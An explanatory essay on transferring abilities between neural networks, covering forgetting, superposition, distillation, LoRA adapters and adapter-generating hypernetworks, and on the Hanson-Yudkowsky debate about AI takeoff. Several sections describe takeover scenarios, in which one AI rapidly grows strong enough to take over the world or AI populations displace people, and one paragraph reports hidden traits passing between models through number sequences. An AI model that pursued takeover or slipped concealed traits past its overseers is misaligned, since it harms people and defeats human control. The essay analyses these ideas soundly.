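# Transferring Knowledge Between Neural Networks Without Full Retraining, and Whether It Lets AI Gain Abilities and Senses Quickly

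## How a neural network holds what it has learned, and what can be passed on

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights automatically by repeatedly running examples through the network, measuring the error in its output, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce that error. Whatever the network has learned is stored in its weights.

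Training a large network this way takes weeks on hundreds of processors. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to transfer an ability, such as translating a language or recognising objects in a photograph, from one trained network to another without repeating the training. If the transfer took little computation and preserved the ability in full, AI systems could gain abilities and senses much faster than each could learn them alone. Whether such a transfer is possible depends on how a network stores what it has learned.

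### One sentence on its way through a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are short words or fragments of longer ones, drawn from a fixed list called the model's vocabulary. For example, the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" should continue with "Austin". A person would work this out by first identifying the state as Texas, which the sentence never mentions. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced this example through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, studied the same example in Gemma-3-4B, an openly available Google model with about four billion weights.

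Gemma first replaces each token with a list of 2,560 numbers. The lists then pass through 34 layers, one after another. Each layer takes the lists, computes something from them with its own weights, and adds the result to them. The list that a token has after a given layer is its representation at that layer. Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023), in *Modular Deep Learning*, describe a network in its simplest form as a chain of functions, which one can write as

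f(x) = f_L( … f_2( f_1(x) ) … )

where x is the input, L is the number of layers, and each function f_i has weights of its own. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. For the Dallas sentence, "Austin" gets 92%. The weights are the same for every sentence, whereas the representations arise afresh each time.

Zahedi and colleagues also examined the steps in between. They used a "lens", a tool that converts a representation from the middle of the network into the words it would most likely lead to. At the token "Dallas", the word "Texas" ranks high from layer 6 and first from layer 28. Because a word that a lens can find may still play no part in the computation, they replaced the part of the Dallas representation at layer 21 that pointed towards "Texas" with one that pointed towards "California". The model's answer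 became "Sacramento", at 89%. In a larger set of such questions, swaps at the city's token redirected the answer 92 to 98% of the time. The state's name was also readable at the last token of the sentence, but the answer did not depend on it there.

### Base models, fine-tuning and forgetting

Developers usually train a language model in two phases. The first and longer phase uses general text and produces a base model. The Allen Institute for AI has documented this process in unusual detail for its Olmo 3 models, which have 7 or 32 billion weights. Their first phase used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, program code and other text, followed by 100 billion tokens of selected material and a further stage on long documents (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The second phase, fine-tuning, continues the training for a shorter time on narrower material.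 Developers call all the fine-tuning stages together "post-training". From the same base model, the institute made Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, and Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning first. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training data at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the amount used in the first phase.

Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned, so the model can get worse at things it did well before. Researchers call this "catastrophic forgetting". Mixing some of the original training data back in helps, but *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) notes that this is rarely possible, because developers keep some or all of the training data for most modern models private.

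The size of the loss varies widely. The studies collected in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) include drops of about 2% and about 10% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and one comparison in which some models degraded sharply while others barely changed. In one of the studies, Kotha and colleagues argue that fine-tuning skews the model towards treating every input as the new task but does not erase the older abilities, which would make the loss partly reversible. *A Deafening Silence* (2026), however, traces much of the forgetting to the output weights of tokens that are rare in the new text, and finds that correcting those weights after training recovers under 5% of the loss. A small change to the training procedure prevented 39% to 68% of the loss in the seven settings where training was stable.

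A more drastic protection is to freeze the network, which means keeping its weights unchanged while something attached to it learns. Pfeiffer and colleagues distinguish three ways to attach a module to a layer: it can modify the layer's weights (for instance by adding to them), put extra numbers in front of the layer's input, or process the layer's output. Detaching the module restores the original behaviour exactly, because the original weights haven't changed, but that behaviour isn't guaranteed while the module is attached.

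### Why a fact cannot be copied out like a file

In Gemma, the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas depends on many weights, each of which also serves many other facts. The fact therefore has no address of its own, unlike a file on a disk, which can be copied from its address without copying anything else.

The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has numbers to represent them with. (A feature is anything the network distinguishes, such as "this is about Texas".) Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A simple illustration in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) has three colours and only two numbers to represent them. One way to do it is to place the colours at equal angles in a plane:

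red = (1, 0), green = (−½, √3/2), blue = (−½, −√3/2)

We can measure how much red a pair of numbers contains by multiplying it entry by entry with the pair for red and adding the results. Red itself gives 1, while green and blue each give −½. If we ignore negative results, we can recover any single colour perfectly. When red and green are both present, measuring either one gives ½, which is weaker but still recognisable. All three together add up to (0, 0), so none of them can be recovered. The scheme therefore works as long as few features are active at once. Language plausibly meets that condition, since most of what a model has learned is irrelevant to a sentence about Dallas.

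Red can't be copied out alone, because its value is in the first number, which also holds part of green and part of blue. The second number also holds more than one colour.

Real networks show the same mixing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how one neuron (a single unit in a layer) may respond to city names, date formats, programming terms and proper names. Research reviewed in *Decom-Renorm-Merge* (2025) indicates that a network can also spread one feature over several neurons. Even when researchers separate the features, they find some with wide uses. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) labels the features active in the Dallas sentence. One responds to Texas and to its cities and counties generally, another promotes the names of capitals and other places from Washington to Canberra, and a third promotes the word "governor". The network produces "Austin" by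 combining such features, all of which it also uses for other tasks.

Researchers can change single facts in a network, which is a serious objection to this picture. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng and colleagues argued that a fact such as the Space Needle's being in Seattle corresponds to a localized computation, and they rewrote such facts by changing weights in one part of the network. But Hase and colleagues, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), found that edits often work even when the usual test places the fact in other layers. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made. Edits also don't reliably meet the requirements in *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which are to hold up when someone rephrases the question, leave other facts unchanged, and preserve the model's general quality. *A Primer on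 the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) lists forgetting and lost performance among the remaining risks.

Editing a fact changes particular weights of a particular model. The same changes would amount to noise in a model whose layers arrange their features differently, so being able to edit a fact in one model doesn't mean being able to export it to another.

### Four places where something can be handed over

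Even if we cannot extract the fact by itself, we can still pass on something that contains it or results from it. We can do this at four points between input and answer, each with very different requirements for the two networks.

| What passes between the networks | In the Dallas example | What the two networks need |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers in the layers that lead from "Dallas" to "Austin" | Matching layers and widths, and normally descent from the same base model |
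| Internal representations | The 2,560 numbers at "Dallas" after layer 21 | Access to the inside of both, and a way to convert one network's lists into the other's |
| Output probabilities | "Austin" at 92%, with the rest spread over the vocabulary | Access to the probabilities, and a shared vocabulary or a way to match two |
| Plain text | "The capital of Texas is Austin." | A receiver that can process the text |

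Weights are the most demanding to transfer. Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, are of similar size and both use lists of 2,560 numbers. But Gemma has 34 layers and Qwen has 36, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026), so their weights don't match one to one. Even two networks with identical shapes can end up with the same feature in different positions, because training starts from random numbers. If two models are fine-tuned from the same base model, their weights still correspond position by position, which makes merging (arithmetic on the weights of several models) possible.

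In an experiment on representations, Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma a question about the capital of Russia and replaced the representation of "Russia" with that of "Japan" from a parallel question. The answer changed from Moscow to Tokyo. Across many pairs of countries, this copying succeeded 99% of the time at the best layer. It worked up to layer 21 and failed from layer 22, by which point the later tokens had already incorporated the necessary information from the country's name. So a copied representation can carry usable content if it is inserted at the right depth. But this copying took place within one network, where the same numbers represent the same content. Two separately trained networks would need a conversion between their representations.

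Output probabilities can be passed on without understanding what goes on inside the network. Besides the answer itself, they show which wrong answers came close. The obstacle is that models have different vocabularies, so their lists of probabilities do not line up. The smaller Qwen3 models have 151,936 vocabulary entries, OLMo 2 has 100,352 and SmolLM2 has 49,152.

Text has the great advantage of working between any two language models, but the receiving model must either train on it or keep it in its input. Distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs, can use either text or probabilities. Text can also carry information that no reader would find in it. In experiments by Cloud and colleagues, a model instructed to be obsessed with cats continued number sequences such as "845, 778, 982". A second model, fine-tuned on the numbers alone, sometimes came to prefer cats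 too. Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), which re-examines the experiments, attributes the effect in its title to LoRA, a way of fine-tuning with small add-on modules.

### Working, being cheap, and losing nothing

"Without full retraining" is a statement about cost, and one can put a number on it:

cost ratio = cost of the transfer ÷ cost of training the ability in from the start

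The resource usually measured is training compute, the amount of calculation that training takes, often counted in GPU-hours (one graphics processor working for one hour). A ratio near 1 means the transfer saves no compute, and a ratio of 0.01 means it takes a hundredth as much.

Ordinary fine-tuning accounted for a small fraction of the compute used to train Olmo 3. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured every stage in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*. The shared stages of the 32-billion-weight model took 1,120,912 GPU-hours. The stages specific to Instruct took another 7,128, about 0.6% of that version's total, and those specific to Think took 96,561, about 8% of its total. Adding Think's behaviour to the same base model therefore took about 13.5 times as many GPU-hours as adding Instruct's.

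These figures understate how much of the compute went to fine-tuning. The shared part includes a round of fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, and counting that round as fine-tuning raises the ratios to about 0.02 and 0.09. Failed runs and experiments have an even larger effect, because they made up 82% of the project's compute and a larger share of the later stages than of the first. Including them raises fine-tuning's share of GPU-hours across both model sizes from about 9% to about 21%. That share still excludes 4.9 million GPU-hours, on a different type of processor, spent generating training data. A published ratio that covers only the last successful run can therefore easily be half the true ratio.

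Using less compute does not guarantee an equally large saving in time. Ettinger and colleagues put the base training of the 32-billion-weight model at about 47 days and the fine-tuning of the first Think version at about nine. Fine-tuning therefore took about a sixth of the combined time but less than a tenth of the GPU-hours.

The ratio also leaves out the compute used to train the source network. If only one other network receives the ability, training the source and transferring the ability may together take more compute than training the receiver directly. If training the source takes S units of compute, each transfer takes T, and k networks receive the ability, the average per receiver is S/k + T, which falls as more networks reuse the source.

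People who write about these methods often conflate three claims that need separate evidence: that a transfer works, that it takes less compute than full retraining, and that it preserves what both networks could do. A transfer works if the receiver does better on the new task than it did before. To show that it saves compute, one must compare the compute it used, including the experiments, with what full retraining would take. To show that it preserves abilities, one must compare the receiver's scores on unrelated tasks with its earlier ones, and its performance on the transferred ability with the source's.

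*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning* (Huang, Cheng and Wang, 2025) reports both how much a model forgets and how well it performs on new tasks. Its method undoes selected parts of the change that fine-tuning made to the weights. By the paper's own measurements on eight datasets, this limits forgetting to 0.25% while maintaining 99.67% accuracy on the new tasks. A model can also succeed at a new task while losing much of what it could do before. In *A Deafening Silence*, LoRA training that also let the model's output weights change increased forgetting 23-fold, even though LoRA is among the least resource-intensive ways to teach a model something new.

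## The forecast that AI systems will gain abilities by sharing them

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts about how AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People in the field call this period takeoff. Among other things, they disagreed about whether AI systems would be able to share what they had learned with one another. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts with later material.

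Yudkowsky expected takeoff to be fast and local, a scenario he and Hanson called "foom". He thought a single system could get far ahead of everyone else because an AI that improves its own design also gets better at improving it. Hanson described the claim as one AI growing within a few weeks, largely by internal means, from a system nobody notices to one strong enough to take over the world.

Hanson also expected fast growth, but spread through a whole economy. In Yudkowsky's summary of that view, many AIs would each match or outdo people in some special field, trade knowledge and skills widely, and improve together. Growth would stay exponential, as it is today, but with a much shorter doubling time. Yudkowsky said he might have misunderstood Hanson, who responded by quoting the part about trade and defending it.

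### Why Yudkowsky thought sharing would be hard

Yudkowsky called what an AI has learned its "cognitive content", as distinct from its design. He pointed out that nobody in 2008 could buy such content ready-made. Someone writing a chess program could get a database of past games, which is raw data, but couldn't buy what another program had learned from those games. Programmers found it easier to let each new program learn from examples again.

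His explanation starts with two AIs that run the same code and see an apple for the first time. Each forms a concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it. Nothing ensures that they store the concept in the same form, so their thoughts are "effectively written in a different language". They could work out that they both have a concept of this apple, because they saw it at the same moment, and build a common language from many such cases. But somebody would have to design that language. Separately trained neural networks have the same problem.

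Yudkowsky expected the barrier to be far higher between AIs of different designs. He had looked over the designs that people proposed at conferences on general AI, and thought it would take an immense amount of work for any two of them to exchange plain facts about the world. He also expected cheaper computing to weaken the incentive to exchange knowledge directly, since it makes relearning from shared data easier. And he suspected that as AIs grew more sophisticated, sharing would get harder before it got easier, possibly until after takeoff had begun. But he thought programmers might build a family of similar AIs to trade content, and that translation problems probably wouldn't stop a superintelligence.

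He applied the same reasoning to improvements in an AI's code. Only a few algorithms catch on across the field. An AI that could understand another system's improvement and fit it into its own different code would already have to be able to do AI research. Many such AIs could be trading improvements only if takeoff had not begun before all of them reached that level.

A separate objection comes from Yudkowsky's argument that any one human ability depends on many specialised parts of the brain exchanging information. A machine that could do biology research at a human level and nothing else would be like an economy that can manufacture toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. If that is right, some of the most valuable abilities can't be transferred in small packages, because they depend mostly on the rest of the mind. The objection is weaker for an ability like reading a new alphabet,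 which adds something narrow to a system that already understands language.

### Why Hanson thought it would become easy

Hanson replied in a post called "Shared AI Wins" that new technologies nearly always appear in a great variety of forms and then converge on one that later looks obvious. Steam-powered cars and pneumatic-tube mail are among the forms that lost. As people learn what works, the advantages of scale and of using what others use lock in the popular approach, and those who stick with odd standards end up on the margins. Hanson argued that AI designs in 2008 were incompatible because visionaries and academics had little reason to make them compatible, and said that companies that sell software try much harder to match standards and share sources.

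Hanson also thought that no group could do without sharing, because an AI would need a vast amount of content and people who start from scratch rarely beat established groups that accumulate improvements together. Earlier in the debate he had given the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart planned to use better tools to build still better tools, which is similar to an AI improving itself. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

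Later developments have weakened part of this case. Hanson's example of shared content was Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge into a database by hand, and he called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence. Language models have since learned most of what they know from ordinary text, without a database like Cyc. In Hanson's defence, that text is a vast amount of content inherited from humans, which he had said an AI would need.

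The argument from standards also has a gap. A standard lets two products work together because people agreed on it beforehand. Developers have converged on the transformer, which processes text through a stack of similar layers and is the design of most current language models, including Gemma and Qwen. But nobody agreed on how a model should represent Texas, and each model learned that separately. A common design therefore lowers the barrier between different architectures but does not solve the problem in the apple example. That problem goes away only if training tends to push separate networks towards similar representations, and neither man had evidence on this in 2008.

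### How sharing bears on the speed of takeoff

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest, but they disputed how easily AIs would be able to copy from one another. Hanson's list of factors included leaks of information and shared standards, which narrow the gap because they let others copy the leader. He thought this was why farming and industry had produced less lopsided outcomes than some earlier innovations. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added that competitors differ more in performance when their designs differ more.

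A simple model makes the connection clearer. Suppose an AI makes r improvements to itself each month, all the other AIs together make R, and a share s of the others' improvements reaches it in usable form. Its monthly gain is then

g = r + s·R

In a hypothetical example, one leading AI makes 10 improvements a month and nine others make one each, and all the improvements are different and equally valuable.

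| Share that gets through (s) | Leader's gain | Gain of each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 14.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 19 | 19 |

Without sharing, the leader gains ten times as much as anyone else. Perfect sharing makes everyone's gains equal and nearly doubles even the leader's. So sharing helps the whole group improve faster but makes it harder for one system to get far ahead of the others.

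The model leaves out compounding, which Yudkowsky cared about most. If improvements also help an AI make further improvements faster, a gap that opens at s = 0 widens every month, while at s = 1 the other AIs speed up along with the leader.

Evidence about sharing therefore can't settle how fast takeoff will be. Yudkowsky's scenario doesn't need sharing, because the AI in it does its own learning and keeps the results. A fast takeoff would still be possible without sharing, and would probably be more concentrated. If sharing were easy, AI systems in general would gain abilities faster, but growth could still be gradual and widely spread, as Hanson expected.

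Yudkowsky argued that even then people would not be safe. AIs might trade insights with one another but couldn't install them in a human brain, which was never designed for upgrades. He compared humans in such an economy to a country that nobody can invest in and that can't adopt new technology. Easy sharing would therefore reduce inequality among AIs but could increase it between AIs and people.

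### Later versions of the forecast

Later writers have mostly treated sharing as an advantage that machines have over brains. Kaj Sotala (2012) and Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), include memory sharing and new sensory modules among the advantages of digital minds. With memory sharing, one mind copies what another has learned instead of studying it. A new sensory module gives a mind a sense it lacked. Both wrote before large language models existed, so their claims concern what digital storage would permit in principle.

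In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton describes a kind of sharing that already happens between exact copies of one model. Digital hardware can run thousands of copies that each learn from a different dataset, then share what they have learned by averaging the changes to their weights. Hinton says this let chatbots such as GPT-4 and Gemini learn thousands of times more than any one person. By contrast, he says, a computer whose knowledge depends on the quirks of its own hardware could pass on that knowledge only by having another machine mimic its outputs, which he likens to education and calls slow and painful.

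Hinton's copies avoid the apple problem because they start from the same weights and keep averaging them, so they don't develop different internal representations. Yudkowsky's two AIs shared only their code and learned separately from the start. The two claims are therefore compatible, and Hinton's doesn't extend to models from different companies. Averaging also doesn't save much computation. A thousand copies that each process one dataset finish far sooner than one copy that processes all thousand, but they do about as much calculation in total. The forecast requires a way to skip most of a large training run, and averaging only completes one faster.

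Beren Millidge (2023) goes further in *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds*, which he labels as more speculative than his earlier essays. (A BCI is a brain-computer interface.) He expected cost to limit the growth of single, ever larger models, because training GPT-4 had cost at least $100 million and he thought a successor would cost more than $1 billion. Specialisation would then bring better returns. Millidge had long assumed that this would mean many small models, but by 2023 he expected people to customise a few large base models, because open-ended tasks require a large model's general common sense.

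These customisations would work as modules that people could combine. His evidence comes from Stable Diffusion, an openly available model that generates images. Users of the website CivitAI download LoRA modules for it, each of which adds a feature such as a visual style. They can mix several by taking a weighted sum, and the results are mostly what one would expect. Millidge compares a population of AIs that exchange code and weights to bacteria, which pass genes directly to one another and so adapt quickly. He thinks that brain-computer interfaces could eventually let people join the exchange and download skills or gain new senses.

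The CivitAI example shows that modules for one base model can combine usefully. It doesn't show whether they would work on unrelated models, because all of them attach to the same model or a close relative. Mixing visual styles is also an easier test than writing code, because small errors can stop a program from running but still leave an image usable. Millidge himself described the use of such combinations outside image generation as largely academic at the time.

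Millidge accepts nearly everything the forecast says about sharing, but he expects a slow takeoff in which no single system races ahead. He sees little evidence that an AI would rapidly improve itself, because a large neural network would have to train a successor to get better weights, which takes substantial time and computation. He also expects slightly worse but cheaper systems to stay competitive. He therefore foresees large competing populations of AIs, much as Hanson did, and worries that they would gradually displace people.

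### The attempt to score the dispute

In 2023 a member of LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI and forecasting, checked whose predictions from the debate had held up. The review, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, sides with Hanson on sharing. AI designs had converged on neural networks and largely on the transformer. Engineers could adapt a language model to handle images without enormous difficulty, and they routinely reused the representations of existing language and image models for new tasks. They could even average the weights of two image generators fine-tuned from the same base and get a sensible mixture. The reviewer concluded that the models' thoughts were "not remotely" in different languages, but granted that people, not the AIs, were doing the exchanging.

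Several readers disagreed. One thought that exchange between two language models was "approximately impossible", apart from training one on the other's outputs, and believed that averaging weights worked only for image generators. Another corrected this with examples from image recognition and language, but said the models must share their starting weights and the early part of their training. The first reader answered that this condition ruled out sharing among the vast majority of large language models. He added that developers who changed a model's architecture basically always trained the new one from scratch.

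In a further reply, this reader agreed with Yudkowsky about how much developers reuse. If sharing were as easy as Hanson expected, developers would be expected to build each system from parts of earlier ones. The reader thought that they mostly retrained and threw the old systems away, to a degree that would surprise even someone with no theory about it.

Some of that waste has an innocent explanation, which is that language models learn from extremely similar collections of text. Most of them therefore know the same things, and joining two of them gains little. One participant used this to explain why engineers put more effort into attaching image models to language models than into joining language models together. He still expected that a model trained on program code and another trained on other text could be joined. Other readers posed the question as a concrete challenge about an English-only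 model and a Japanese-only model.

These disagreements are partly about what counts as sharing. When hobbyists fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on text that GPT-4 had written, the smaller models picked up some of GPT-4's behaviour. This could count as a trade in cognitive content, because GPT-4 had already processed the information, which makes the text more than raw data. But the smaller models still had to learn from examples, as Yudkowsky had said they would. Both sides can therefore cite this very common practice in support of their view.

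Later research shows that "approximately impossible", the strongest of the sceptical claims, went too far. *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a method in which one model passes its internal numbers to another in the middle of a task. Performance improved by up to 27% over communication in words, with less than a quarter of the compute and no extra training. However, the method helps the receiving model only with the task at hand and does not permanently give it a new ability.

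*Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them* reports that one trained model can hold knowledge another lacks, even when the first is the weaker of the two. Standard distillation was unreliable at transferring this knowledge, but a modified procedure worked between nearly all the pairs of models in the experiments. This is strong evidence that a stronger model can learn from a weaker one. It doesn't show how much two language models trained on nearly the same text could learn from each other.

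Overall, the review puts Hanson slightly ahead of Yudkowsky but warns that the sample of predictions is small. A later comment argues that if people still seriously dispute who was right after the results are in, the original predictions may have been too vague to score. That seems fair here, because Hanson didn't specify how easy sharing would have to be, and Yudkowsky didn't specify how much sharing would prove him wrong.

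### Five premises

The forecast is easier to test when split into the five claims below. All five must be true to a considerable degree for AI systems to accumulate abilities and senses quickly by sharing them.

1. *Separately trained networks are compatible enough.* Some conversion between them is acceptable if it is small and works for abilities that nobody used in building it. The premise would be in trouble if transfers succeeded only between descendants of one base model. It would also be in trouble if two networks' representations matched closely on paper but the receiving network couldn't use what it was given.

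2. *A transfer costs a small fraction of training the ability in from the start.* The premise would fail if the savings disappeared once one counted failed attempts and the source's training. High costs in use would count against the premise as well, for instance if the receiver had to keep running the source network alongside its own. So would a cost that rose as fast as the cost of training when models got larger.

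3. *Abilities add up without damaging one another.* One successful addition shows little about this. If each new ability cost a model 2% of its performance on everything earlier, ten additions would leave 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, of the original performance. The evidence to look for is how scores on old tasks change as the number of additions grows, and whether the model can use two added abilities together on a task that needs both.

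4. *Abilities survive the move to the next base model.* Developers replace their base models often, and an add-on that fits only the old one is lost. Suppose people add 20 abilities in each generation and a fraction c of the existing stock carries over. The stock then levels off at 20/(1 − c): 20 abilities if nothing carries over, 40 if half does, and 200 if nine tenths do. Having to rebuild most add-ons for every new model would therefore put a low ceiling on accumulation, even if each one were cheap.

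5. *There is something worth sharing.* The receiver must lack the ability, and must be unlikely to pick it up anyway in its next round of ordinary training. Evidence that leading models know much the same things, or that a new base model usually matches the specialised versions of the old one, would count against this. The premise looks safest for senses, because a model that has only ever processed text has no sight to begin with, and most doubtful for general knowledge that every developer takes from the same web pages.

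## Adapters: storing a new ability in a small add-on

An adapter is a small module that developers attach to a frozen network and train on one task, so one base model can serve many tasks, each with its own adapter. Adapters are the closest thing in use today to the tradable abilities in the forecast, because they are small files that people can copy, swap and remove. Whether a model could accumulate abilities this way depends on how much an adapter can hold and what happens when the model uses several.

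### From bottleneck adapters to LoRA

Neil Houlsby and colleagues brought adapters to language models in 2019 by inserting small networks into each layer of a frozen model. Each network compresses the list of numbers it receives to a much shorter list, applies a simple non-linear function, expands the result to the original length and adds it to the original list. The short list is the "bottleneck" that gave the design its name. With lists of 4,096 numbers and a bottleneck of 64, an adapter has about 2 × 4,096 × 64 = 524,288 weights. The model has to run these extra steps for every token, which slows it down.

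Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, avoided the delay by changing the layer's existing weights instead. Most of a layer's weights form matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A matrix W with d rows and d columns turns a list x of d numbers into a new list, Wx. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

A has r rows and d columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The rank, r, is much smaller than d. Multiplying x by A gives r numbers, each a weighted sum of x's entries. Multiplying those numbers by B gives a correction of length d, which the model adds to Wx. At rank 1, the adapter computes only one number from the input and can shift the output only along one direction. A higher rank allows more numbers and more directions. B starts at zero, so an untrained adapter changes nothing.

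For d = 4,096 and r = 16, the count is:

- full matrix: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights
- LoRA: 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights, or 0.78% as many

After training, a developer can multiply B by A and add the result to W once, so the model runs exactly as fast as before. If the developer keeps BA separate instead, a server can hold one base model and many adapters, and use a different adapter for each request.

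Memory and computation fall much less than the number of trained weights, which drops to 0.78% in the example above. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues trained 10,000 times fewer weights but needed only three times less GPU memory, because the frozen weights still take up space. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025) counts the operations. For each token that passes through a d × d matrix, full fine-tuning takes about 3d² multiply-and-add steps: d² to compute the output, d² to carry the error signal back through the matrix, and d² to work out how each weight should change. LoRA still needs the first 2d² but replaces the rest with 6dr. In the example above, that makes 33.9 million steps instead of 50.3 million, or 67%. Training an adapter therefore takes little computation mainly because fine-tuning is short, which is also true of full fine-tuning.

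### How much an adapter can hold

Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two collections of text, one for following instructions and one for reasoning. It compared adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning, using the best learning rate (the size of the adjustments to the weights) for each, and measured how well the models predicted the text. High-rank adapters learned as fast as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters matched it at first, then fell behind as they kept learning, but less efficiently. The lower the rank, the earlier this happened. The lab's explanation is that these adapters had run out of capacity.

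Where the adapter sits also matters. A transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and holds most of the weights. Adapters on the attention part alone did worse than adapters on the feed-forward part, even with about the same number of weights (0.25 billion and 0.24 billion, respectively). LoRA's performance also dropped more than full fine-tuning's when the model processed many examples between weight updates, and raising the rank did not help.

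An adapter's size gives a rough estimate of how many facts it could hold. The lab cites a 2024 study by Allen-Zhu and Li, which found that networks can store about 2 bits per weight. A rank-1 adapter on all the matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million weights, so it could hold up to about 6 million bits. If one fact took 50 bits, a figure chosen only for illustration, the adapter could hold up to about 120,000 facts. The real limit is probably lower, because the study used synthetic data and very long training. The lab calls it an open question how much capacity learning from real text requires.

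Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and gets a reward for correct answers, needs far less capacity. In the lab's mathematics experiments, even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each. If each attempt yields one bit of information (right or wrong), the run provided only about 320,000 bits, and the adapter had about ten times that many weights.

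So few bits cannot contain much mathematics. The base model must already have contained most of what it needed, and the adapter changed how the model used it. This kind of adapter is therefore a poor example of transferring knowledge, because it would presumably do little for a base model that had never learned the mathematics.

LoRA does worse than full fine-tuning in some comparisons. In *TLoRA* (2026), standard LoRA scored 44.8% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, while full fine-tuning reached about 52.3%. The adapter probably wasn't too small, since it had 320 million trainable weights. LoRA-GA, a variant with the same number of weights but different starting values, scored 58.2%. How an adapter is trained can evidently matter more than its size. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA works best with a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so an experiment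 that uses the same rate for both can easily understate how well one of them performs.

### Networks that write adapters

Normally each adapter requires its own training data and training run. *Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) removed both requirements by training a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights. The hypernetwork takes a description of a task in ordinary language, which a separate model first converts into a list of numbers, and produces the A and B matrices for every layer of the base model. The main experiments used Mistral-7B-Instruct and adapters of rank 8, with 3.4 million weights each.

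They trained the hypernetwork on 479 language tasks with 128 descriptions each, and then gave it descriptions of benchmarks that it had not trained on. Charakorn and colleagues compared the results with two kinds of ordinary adapter:

| | Average of eight benchmarks | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral without an adapter | 60.0 | 40.9 |
| One adapter trained on all the training tasks | 71.9 | 47.5 |
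| Adapter generated from a description | 73.9 | 45.8 |
| Adapter trained on the benchmark itself | 75.8 | 53.5 |

On average, the generated adapters achieved 88% of the gain from training on each benchmark. But a single general adapter already achieved 75%, so tailoring the adapter to the description raised the average score by only two points. The average also overstates how well the generated adapters did, because on two of the eight benchmarks the adapters trained for the purpose had overfitted, meaning they had learned their training examples too closely and did badly on new ones. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a text, the adapter trained on the benchmark scored 92.6 and the generated one only 66.5. The method seems good at getting a model to handle familiar kinds of question properly, but much less good at replacing training on the task.

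The researchers also tried training the hypernetwork to copy existing adapters. With nine adapters, the copies worked as well as the originals. As the number of tasks grew towards 479, the copies kept only about 65% of the originals' performance, and a hypernetwork trained this way did not generalise to new tasks. The researchers traced this to the fact that adapters for similar tasks did not have similar weights. This suggests that it may be hard to identify an adapter's ability from its weights, even among adapters for the same base model.

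*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) generates an adapter from a document, so that the model can answer questions about the text without having it in its input. The frozen base model first processes the document, and the hypernetwork converts the resulting representations into a rank-8 adapter. During training, a copy of the base model with the document in its input acts as the teacher, and the hypernetwork learns to produce adapters that make the model give the same answers without the document. The training set had about 3.2 million texts.

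Generating an adapter for Gemma-2-2B took under a second. On SQuAD, a reading test, the model with the adapter reached about 82% of the score it got with the passage in its prompt. By the same measure, it reached 86%, 48% and 53% on three tests with long documents. Training a separate adapter for each document, on 25 questions made up by another model, gave 75%, 53% and 48% on those tests. So the generator roughly matched or beat a modest amount of ordinary training. Training on the actual test question did better, at 90% to 104%, but is impossible in normal use. With Mistral-7B, none of the methods that store a long document in weights did much better than having no document at all.

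Training the generator for Gemma took about five days on eight H200 processors, or 960 GPU-hours. Separate training took about 465 seconds per long document on one H200, so 960 GPU-hours would be enough for roughly 7,400 documents. The generator saves computation only beyond that number, and the threshold would be higher if it included the computation used to produce the generator's training data.

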